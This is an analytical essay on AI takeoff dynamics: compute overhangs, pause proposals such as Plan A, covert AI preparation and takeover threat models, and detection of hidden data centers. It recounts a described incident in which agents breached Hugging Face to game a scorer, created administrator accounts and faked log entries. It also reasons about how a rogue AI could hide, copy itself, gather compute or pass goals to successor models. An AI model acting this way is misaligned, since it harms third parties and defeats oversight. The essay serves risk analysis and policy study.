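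Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's engineers reported, each point added about 9% to productivity. That was too little for the feedback loop to sustain itself, which would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold. If productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%.

This result is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate by Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, counting everything developers do after the initial training. If research effort still only triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the required increase falls from 15% to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, given how much more compute OpenAI uses for coding agents, which would raise the requirement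 again. With the twofold gain, feedback is too weak in either case.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that their calculation is rough and that the effect of each additional point is probably increasing. Chan and colleagues read the same evidence as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold. The two papers are compatible, because one is about whether today's partly automated research can sustain its own acceleration, and the other is mainly about what would happen if AIs did all the research.

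Steady scores can't settle the question either. Burtsev shows that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary progress, especially if each development cycle is long. The companies have better evidence than outsiders because they know how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AIs that do research, and they could measure how much more their teams discover with each new model.

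## Pauses that let hardware accumulate

Spare chips can also build up during a pause, for example if governments cap the size of training runs for three years while factories keep making chips. Opponents of a pause often argue that it would only replace several years of gradual progress with one jump when the cap ends. According to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this in 2023 as a reason for moving as fast as possible.

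AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone gets around it, and developers then catch up to where they would have been without it. If they catch up completely after a three-year cap, they make three years of progress almost at once, but if they only resume the old rate, everything arrives three years late and there is no jump. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

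The relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly indicates the size of the jump. If a developer's compute quadrupled every year during the three-year cap, it would have 64 times as much at the end. A training run 64 times larger would add about 27 points, or almost two years of progress at the recent pace. The third year of progress would have to come from better algorithms, which researchers could keep developing if the cap covered only large training runs. A pause that also stopped algorithmic research would therefore lead to a smaller jump.

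A jump like this doesn't automatically put anyone ahead, because the cap ends for everybody. AI Impacts points out that a cap can even erase the leader's advantage by giving weaker developers time to reach it. One developer would get a lead only if it had far more chips than the others or started earlier.

### Would developers have the chips, and could they use them?

A cap on the largest training runs would probably not stop companies from buying chips. Epoch AI found that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they all split their compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did, the cap would affect at most a quarter of the world's AI chips. The actual share would be lower, because most research compute goes to experiments, many of which would be small enough to continue. Chip makers also have more orders than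 they can fill, so other buyers would take many of the chips the developers no longer wanted.

A long or strict pause would reduce demand for hardware more. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers partly because they expect better models, and investors would fund fewer data centers if they doubted the pause would end. The leading developers' share of compute is also growing, so chip makers will depend on them more each year. The overhang argument is therefore most convincing for a weak pause, which would leave the AI business mostly intact.

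Developers would then have to use the chips to train better models. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months in the four years before OpenAI trained GPT-4, a developer in 2018 would have needed 64 times as much compute to match it. A company with GPT-4's budget in 2018 would have got a much worse model, even if it had managed to make such a large run work.

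Developers also learn from earlier training runs, so AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A cap weakens all of these effects, so AI Impacts considers a full catch-up even less realistic. The few historical precedents don't show how much of the lost progress developers would recover.

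### How the limit ends

A cap could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a rival country demonstrated an impressive AI. Developers might also evade it. Inspectors can find training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than runs above 10²⁰, and detection gets harder as compute becomes cheaper. If only one country has a cap, developers elsewhere can exceed it, which gives that country a reason to drop it.

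AI Impacts suggests that governments should plan how a compute ceiling will end when they introduce it. They could raise it gradually or replace it with audits that test models for dangerous abilities. Suppose developers have 64 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If the government raised the ceiling fourfold every six months, it would take three years to catch up with the developers' compute, so they would bring their extra chips into use gradually instead of all at once. This works only if the government controls how the ceiling ends, which it wouldn't if a treaty collapsed.

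### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, recommended a policy that would deliberately increase the stock of chips. In its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) from 2030 to 2040. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Thomas Larsen defending the plan. Larsen says developers should scale quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and only then pause.

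Governments would slow software progress while allowing compute to grow. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Publication would make algorithmic research less profitable, since competitors could copy the results. The AI Futures Project sees that as an advantage. But a participant in the online discussion of the plan reports that one of its authors has since conceded that regulators would have to do the essential part of the slowing.

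The plan's authors have several reasons for preferring progress through compute:

- More compute allows developers to get high ability from very large models that reason in readable text. Smaller models might need "neuralese", a kind of internal reasoning that people can't read, to do equally well.
- A hidden project can copy published software, but it can't copy chips, and the scenario gives such a project only about 500,000 H100e, compared with some 200 million in the world in early 2029.
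- Governments can destroy data centers if the deal fails, whereas they can't make researchers forget an algorithm.

Another critic in the discussion doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. An agency would have to recognize a dangerous technique in a vaguely written paper and persuade foreign governments to act before other companies had copied it. The critic trusts governments more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. If this is right, Plan A would have trouble preventing the software feedback loop it is supposed to delay, and the loop would start with far more hardware.

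### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures for studying fire. The extra chips would help researchers make AI safer if the deal held, but if it broke down, they would make an intelligence explosion much faster than if nobody had paused.

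His numbers come from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the world's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which is a factor of five every year. It then grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson rounds this to a 100-fold increase by the start of 2033 and a further 100-fold increase by 2040. The AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If that is true at every scale:

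speed-up = (increase in compute)^0.7

The exponent is 0.7 because 10^0.7 is about 5. The results for the two dates are:

- 2033: 100-fold compute is two tenfold steps, so the speed-up is 5 × 5 = 25.
- 2040: 10,000-fold compute is four tenfold steps, so the speed-up is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or roughly 600.

An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The 2040 figure is much less certain, even if the formula is right. The speed-up in 2040 is about 240 times if growth after 2034 is at the low end of the scenario's range, and about 1,600 times if it is at the high end.

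These factors are also for the world as a whole. Davidson puts the United States' share of compute at 80% before the deal and 35% in 2040, and China's at 8% and 20%. If each country used all its own chips, the United States would then have about 4,400 times as much compute as before the deal, and China would have 25,000 times as much. The same formula gives speed-ups of about 350 for the United States and 1,200 for China, so the country that was behind would gain more from the plan.

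#### Does the exponent hold?

An exponent of 0.7 already includes diminishing returns, since ten times as many chips give only five times the speed. But nobody has observed how a 10,000-fold increase in compute affects AI research when algorithms stay nearly fixed. If the exponent were 0.5, the speed-up would be tenfold in 2033 and 100-fold in 2040, so a modest error in the exponent changes the 2040 estimate by a factor of six.

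The exponent probably also falls as compute grows, because experiments and training runs include steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose the original explosion takes a year and a small share of that year consists of such waiting. If the formula applies only to the rest, the explosion takes this long:

| Share of the year that chips can't shorten | 100 times the compute (2033) | 10,000 times the compute (2040) |
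| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |

If 5% of the year is waiting, no amount of compute can make the explosion more than 20 times faster. AIs might avoid some of the waiting, for instance by predicting experimental results, but they would need to remove nearly all of it to finish within a day. So the 2033 estimate is much easier to believe than the 2040 one.

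Davidson's objection doesn't depend on the 14-hour figure, though, because even nineteen days would give governments very little time to discover a violation, agree on what it meant and respond. The table also leaves out the algorithms that the consortium had forbidden. By 2040 there would be a public collection of them, and a country that broke the deal could use them all at once.

How much harm the extra chips could do depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up 100-fold could hardly make matters worse. But a shortage of compute might otherwise have prevented any software-driven explosion, in which case the plan could create the danger. The number of countries and companies with enough chips to start an explosion would also grow during the 2030s, and each would have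 to worry that another might start first.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. Its solution is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and the chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centers.

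*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, says using third countries is meant to keep the destruction bloodless, so that it doesn't start a world war. The arrangement would apply to compute built after the deal. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", where its rival couldn't destroy them.

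Plan A resembles an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called mutual assured AI malfunction. They argued that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Their proposal relies on AI projects already being fairly easy to sabotage, while Plan A would deliberately make them easy to sabotage.

For MACD to work, a country has to detect cheating and shut down the chips before the explosion gives the cheater what it wants. Davidson doubts this would happen fast enough. Millions of expert-level AIs could search for weaknesses in the monitoring system, and the cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to defend the buildings. It could also keep copying its best models and algorithms to a safe place. Even if it lost its data centers, it would start the race to rebuild with much better software.

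#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson's main worry is that a country that could destroy its rival's chips might decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. Under MACD, the threat of retaliation is supposed to enforce the deal, but it would also discourage China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centers in return.

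Destroying the data centers would also leave China further behind in compute. In 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed everything outside cold storage. A Chinese government that mainly wanted to win the race would be better off leaving the data centers alone. It would have reason to destroy them only if it thought an uncontrolled AI was a greater danger than an American victory.

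The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. By then these might make up most of the physical economy, and leaders would have only days or hours to decide whether to give them up. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin both countries.

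Stopping the messages would be a much less drastic first step than bombing. If the shutdown mechanism worked, China could turn off the American chips while it investigated, and turn them on again if its suspicions proved wrong. The United States would presumably turn off China's chips too, but neither country would have lost its chips permanently. Davidson's argument about what a country would lose by responding is therefore much weaker against a temporary shutdown. His point that a cheater could disable the mechanism in advance still applies, so a shutdown would need hardware that both governments trusted.

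The countries that host the data centers would also have a say. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than as governments with their own interests. He adds that making data centers vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable. The plan would be even harder to arrange with three powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country alone could shut down Europe's AI. China and Europe could then break the deal together, and the United States could not stop them.

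### Limiting the chips too

Davidson would rather start with the opposite policy, banning new chips and chip factories while allowing slow progress in software. If that proved too dangerous, governments could switch to building more data centers. They would be reluctant to switch in the other direction, because that would mean destroying very valuable property.

Davidson's alternative has drawbacks. Software can leak to hidden projects much more easily than chips can. He thinks better security would help, as would algorithms that work only at very large scale or only on particular chips. Developers would also have to learn sooner how to make AIs safe when nobody can read their reasoning. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but leans towards starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse.

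In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter agreement. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A coalition led by the United States and China would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, find existing AI chips and move them to monitored sites, and track new ones.

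The research restrictions would reduce the stock of unused algorithms, which would keep growing under a cap on training alone. The agreement would track chips, but the main components that Scher and colleagues list for it don't include a limit on chip production. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could together do 10²⁴ FLOP in under three minutes. No real training run could use them that efficiently, but the comparison shows how much computing power would be available if the agreement collapsed while the chips still existed.

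The AI Futures Project describes a complete shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A. A commenter on Plan A argues that if companies could keep building factories and designing better chips during the shutdown, AI might advance much faster once it ended. The commenter thinks chip research may be the most important thing to stop. If chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the same money would buy 14 times as much compute after ten years and 190 times as much after twenty.

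Another commenter proposes that governments destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make advanced chips. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AIs again would then take 10 to 20 years, even if the deal failed and everyone started racing, which would give governments time to make a new deal. This is the most direct remedy for an overhang because it removes many of the chips that a developer could suddenly start using.

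In reply, the AI Futures Project said that such a plan might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would be tiny compared with the legal projects in Plan A, but it might be the most powerful AI project in a world that had destroyed most of its chips, and it could gain a lead through a decade of slow work on algorithms. The commenter answered that GPUs probably break after about five years of use and that spies would probably discover the project. Its owners might make the chips last longer by using them less, but that would slow their research.

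The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that racing ahead would not avoid an overhang. Even if training the first very capable AI took most of the world's chips, those chips could run copies of it as soon as training ended. It also argues that releasing smarter models as soon as possible would not solve the underlying problem, which is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want.

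The same page calls Altman's reasoning hollow because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong. If chips accumulate during a pause that then collapses, progress could still be faster than with no pause. Whether that is worse also depends on what researchers learn during the pause. Someone who expects ten extra years to make AI much safer could reasonably accept a faster takeoff afterwards.

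## Covert preparation by an AI system

During a pause, developers can accumulate chips openly, but an AI might also gather resources in secret. This covert preparation is the third of four phases in Bostrom's account of how an AI might take over the world, which Grace summarizes in another reading-group post, *Superintelligence 8*:

1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, but people still do most of the work.
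2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and its abilities rise rapidly.
3. Covert preparation: the AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. It may escape onto the internet, earn or steal money, buy computing power and recruit people to help it.
4. Overt implementation: the AI is now strong enough to do without secrecy. It carries out its plan openly, perhaps starting with an attack on anyone who could oppose it.

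Bostrom places covert preparation after the intelligence explosion. By then the AI would have what he calls superpowers, which are abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. He lists six: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI with all six could presumably hide anything, so anyone who accepts the intelligence explosion will find covert preparation easy to believe.

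But an AI might start hiding earlier, because it needs more chips before it can improve further. Spare hardware matters much more in this case. Hiding would be much harder, since the AI would be only about as capable as the people watching it.

Both versions assume that the AI has a goal that outlasts its current task, and that it does better by waiting than by acting at once. It also has to hide what it is doing and gain resources in the meantime, or waiting would get it nothing.

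### Weeks or decades

The hidden phase could be short in Bostrom's account, because he thinks a single human accomplice would probably be enough to complete it. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a much slower version. His AI gathers resources, earns people's trust and becomes part of power grids, financial systems, health care and supply chains. After a few decades, people depend on it so heavily that they can no longer resist. Yampolskiy argues that an AI could wait this long because it might be functionally immortal.

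If an AI prepares covertly for only a short time, people have no time to notice what is happening. Longer preparation could also escape notice, even if people watched almost everything the AI did, because it would gain most of its influence by doing useful work. An AI that prepared this slowly would not need spare hardware or a sudden jump in capability.

It would need to survive, though, and the fact that software doesn't age is not enough. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and a 90% chance if it hides for ten years. Let q be the risk each year that someone discovers, retrains or replaces it. Waiting is better only if:

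0.9 × (1 − q)^10 > 0.1

This requires q to be below about 20%. Developers now release better models several times a year, so the real risk for any one model is probably far higher. An AI could reduce the risk by passing its goal on to later models or by copying itself elsewhere. If it can do neither, it has a reason to act early, while it is still weak, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. Another AI with different goals might also get ahead of it.

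Yampolskiy's scenario is very hard to test because an AI that was gaining trust would look the same for years as one that was just useful. Companies are also handing work over to AI for ordinary commercial reasons, so AI systems will gain a lot of influence whether or not any of them plans to use it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on the shorter version comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

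OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all shared, and one of them started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

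On July 11, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others dropped their own projects to help. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. The attackers got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the attack three days later. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

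#### What the agents wanted

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand the program that scored their test. They already knew how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get stored runs of the test that might show how the scorer worked and help them get around this check. OpenAI had never turned the check on.

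OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score.

The agents in this incident sought access only to pass the test, so it isn't an example of covert preparation, even though parts of it look like one. The agents collected passwords and stored files with another company, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. An AI preparing to take power might do all of this too.

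The incident shows that a goal can outlast the agent that started with it. About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its research to a newly arrived agent with the same task. The founder was running out of computing budget and the successor had more, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor then coordinated hundreds of agents. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A plan could therefore survive in written notes, as long as new agents kept reading them and adopting the plan.

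The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. METR found that they joined it because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they generally tended to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit spread to unofficial channels. Some agents had also received rewards during training for cheating or for using off-limits parts of their environment.

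All of this could happen without an AI that wants power. A large group of agents could take over computers because each agent is trying to finish a task and is inclined to help the others. Developers would find this easier to correct than a hidden long-term goal, since they can change the tasks and rewards, but the agents could still do a lot of damage before anyone stopped them.

#### Did they hide?

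METR found that at least 20% of the agents it examined were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained at least one faked entry, and all of these entries were apparently small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and they discussed the plan openly in their written reasoning, which investigators could read.

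The two investigations differ on how well the tampering worked. METR says the agents altered entries in the records it received. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. They may be describing different logs. In either case, a technique that gives a scorer a false record might also deceive a person who relies on that record.

METR can't rule out that it missed more subtle tampering. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of it, although some of the attackers had used the same model. METR found that the model often accepted the attacking agent's point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the model didn't clearly identify this as deceptive. This makes using one AI to watch another less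 reassuring, even if the two aren't working together.

The agents did leave many traces. They had been exchanging messages through the shared service since May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, after the shared service crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI blocked the known routes and restarted the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not yet realize how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

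So the agents remained free to act for weeks without trying hard to hide from people. This is worrying for anyone who expects an AI's mistakes to give it away, because a trace helps only if someone understands it and has the authority to act. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but such a system would be far less useful with AIs that reason in a form people can't read.

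Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory" (Defense One, 2026). Kokotajlo, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, points out that the incident combined abilities already seen separately. He expects AIs with longer-term goals to go much further. We can't tell from the incident whether AIs will develop such goals. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

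### Could an AI live somewhere else?

The agents' models ran on OpenAI's chips. Many runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the attack faded. To keep running regardless of its developer's decisions, an AI would have to copy itself to other machines and run there.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills this would take. Its benchmark *RepliBench* (2025) contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copies running. The best model in the first round of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when it got ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in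 only nine groups. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

By the end of 2025, AISI reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for models in 2023. It said that a real attempt would still be unlikely to work, and it had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

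High scores on separate tasks can also overstate an AI's chance of completing the whole sequence. If an AI had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, its chance of completing all four in a row would be only 13%. It could try again after a failure, but each failed attempt might alert someone.

These tests are now old, and newer models are almost certainly better at some of the skills. In July, on real systems, agents found working passwords, ran programs on other companies' machines and coordinated their work for days. AISI's caution about real conditions is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025. But breaking into a system is only one part of replication. The agents did not have to earn money, pay for chips or keep running after OpenAI shut them down.

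### How much compute could it gather unnoticed?

A single copy would need little hardware. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes and would fit on three H100s. At the high recent price of $4.50 an hour per chip, these would cost about $320 a day. A model ten times larger would need about 30 chips and cost about $3,200 a day. An AI that had obtained its own weights and got past the identity checks might therefore be able to keep itself running on a modest online income.

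Surviving would not give the AI system a lead over anyone. The next table compares some larger amounts of compute with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | H100e | Share of OpenAI's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of a 200-billion-parameter model | 3 | almost nothing |
| All 1,200 agents on the July message board (rough guess) | 14 to 1,400 | less than 0.1% |
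| $30 million spent on one month's rent at $4.50 an hour | 9,300 | 0.5% |
| One percent of OpenAI's chips | 17,400 | 1% |

The rental row is based on $30 million of rented compute, about the most a buyer can get with almost no lead time. On 9,300 H100e, an AI could run about 2,300 to 74,000 copies of the 200-billion-parameter model, depending on how long the copies reason and how much memory they need. That is at least comparable to the research staff of a large AI company, but the copies would occupy all the chips, leaving none for experiments.

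If the AI used the chips for a month-long training run instead, the run would be about a fiftieth the size of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example. According to the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the resulting model would score about 26 points lower, which is almost two years of progress. The AI would need much better algorithms than its former developer just to keep up.

#### Staying inside the developer

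OpenAI already has far more compute than an AI could quietly rent. An AI inside the company would also not have to explain where its money came from, and heavy use of chips there wouldn't look strange.

The July incident gives a rough idea of how little compute unsanctioned work might use. The agents' transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If each of the 1,200 agents produced 10 million tokens in five days, and each H100 generated 2,000 tokens per second, 14 chips would have been enough. If the research model used 100 times as much compute per token, they would have needed 1,400. Either number would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in usage at a company with more than a million chips. A developer would have to look at what its agents were doing, because it could learn almost nothing from the amount of compute they used.

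Training a rival model would be harder to hide. If OpenAI's final training runs still take a tenth of its research compute, and research takes half of the total, those runs use about 5% of the total. An AI that secretly controlled 1% of the total could train a model with a fifth of the official model's compute, which would leave the rival model about 10 points, or nine months, behind.

It would make much more sense for the AI to influence the official training run. An AI that helps choose the training data, or writes the code that rewards good answers, might pass its own goal to the next model without taking any chips. The developer would then pay for the whole run and deploy the new model. This would also solve the patient AI's problem of surviving from one generation to the next.

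This route is getting easier as developers automate research, but other people and AIs still review the code, and researchers test each new model before release. An AI would have to hide its influence from all these reviewers and testers without knowing exactly which tests they would use. Nobody has shown that a current model can do this reliably over several generations of models.

### Why hidden growth might be slow

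An AI outside its developer could try to grow by investing its earnings in more chips. Suppose it starts with the 9,300 H100e in the table and adds 20% every month, which would be an extraordinary return for any business. After two years it would have about 740,000 H100e, more than SpaceX's AI developer had at the end of 2025. Its rent would be about $2.4 billion a month, nearly twice what Anthropic agreed to pay for its share of the two Colossus sites. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute every year, the AI would still need more than six years to catch up.

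Long before then, it would be one of the largest customers in a market that is already short of chips. A secret human-run project could attribute such spending to an existing company or government department. An AI would have to create a convincing company or persuade people to run one for it. It could split its purchases among hundreds of smaller companies, but someone would still have to supply the power and buildings for the chips.

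Making the money might also attract attention. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worried about an AI that became so good at trading that it gained control of a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let a single trader become that dominant. Governments might not act so drastically, but power gained through property would still be vulnerable, because owners keep what they have only as long as courts, banks and governments recognize their claims.

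An AI might gain wealth faster by stealing it than by producing it. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* argued that an AI wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could steal wealth faster than the world created it. In a $100 trillion world economy growing 3% a year, the AI would have to steal more than $3 trillion every year, which is too much to go unnoticed.

Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to productive work than to theft or war. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate the property of an economically dominant company than to let it steal the world's resources without serious consequences. He also said he would be quite surprised if the world were still completely unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. The commenter replied that an AI could create separate copies to take the blame for its crimes and, like the Italian mafia,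 combine theft with legitimate businesses and weaken the police from within.

The July incident partly supports both of them. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and ended it within days, and OpenAI later shut down the model responsible. But OpenAI took more than two months from the first messages to understand what its agents were doing. Christiano's expectation about preparedness now looks somewhat optimistic, at least for AI companies.

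#### Might a capable AI need very little?

Bostrom would probably give the rental calculations little weight. He argues that a superintelligence's power comes from its intelligence rather than its physical abilities, so it could start with almost nothing and obtain everything else through one willing accomplice. If it could invent a powerful new technology, it wouldn't have to become one of the largest buyers of chips.

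The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that intelligence brings so much power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. A commenter adds that modern humans owe most of their abilities to knowledge and tools that earlier generations built. An AI has already read much of that knowledge, which weakens this objection, but it would still need laboratories, materials and time to produce anything new.

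If Bostrom is right, a superintelligent AI needs hardly any hidden compute, and a hardware overhang matters mainly for how the AI became superintelligent. A weaker AI would need a lot of hidden compute, and gathering it outside its developer would be slow and easy to notice. It would have a better chance inside the developer, where a large increase in compute looks like normal growth and people expect AI to help build the next model.

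## Covert projects by governments and companies

People can also hide AI development, in some ways more easily than an AI can. A government can own buildings, hire researchers and pay large electricity bills without first setting up a business.

Covert projects differ in what they hide. One project might hide an entire data center. Another might hide what the chips in a well-known data center are doing, for example by training a forbidden model on machines that officially serve customers. A company can also run its data centers openly but not tell anyone how good its newest model is. Satellites help only with finding hidden buildings. Inspectors need access to the chips or their records to learn what a known data center is doing, and someone has to test a secret model to learn what it can do.

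### What gives a large site away

A large site for AI chips needs a lot of power, and it needs a lot of cooling because the chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and only around 500 data centers in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts.

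*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders can find a facility as it gets smaller, and finds that cooling is the most useful sign. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers next to a small building looks odd. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

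| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Largest 100-day training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hotels and hospitals | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

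The last column assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100e, as in the earlier examples.

Satellite images can reveal data centers down to about 10 megawatts. This limit comes from one test of a program that searches the images for data centers. The program detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single public test can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

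Electricity records are less conclusive. A data center uses about the same amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Investigators can still use power records to narrow the search if they combine them with other signs. If satellites and power records each had an independent 70% chance of exposing a site, only 9% of sites would escape both.

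Large projects also need building permits, suppliers and staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as sources of information, and rates using them as highly feasible within a year. People may be the best source on a project whose building looks ordinary, but a small site employs fewer people who could talk.

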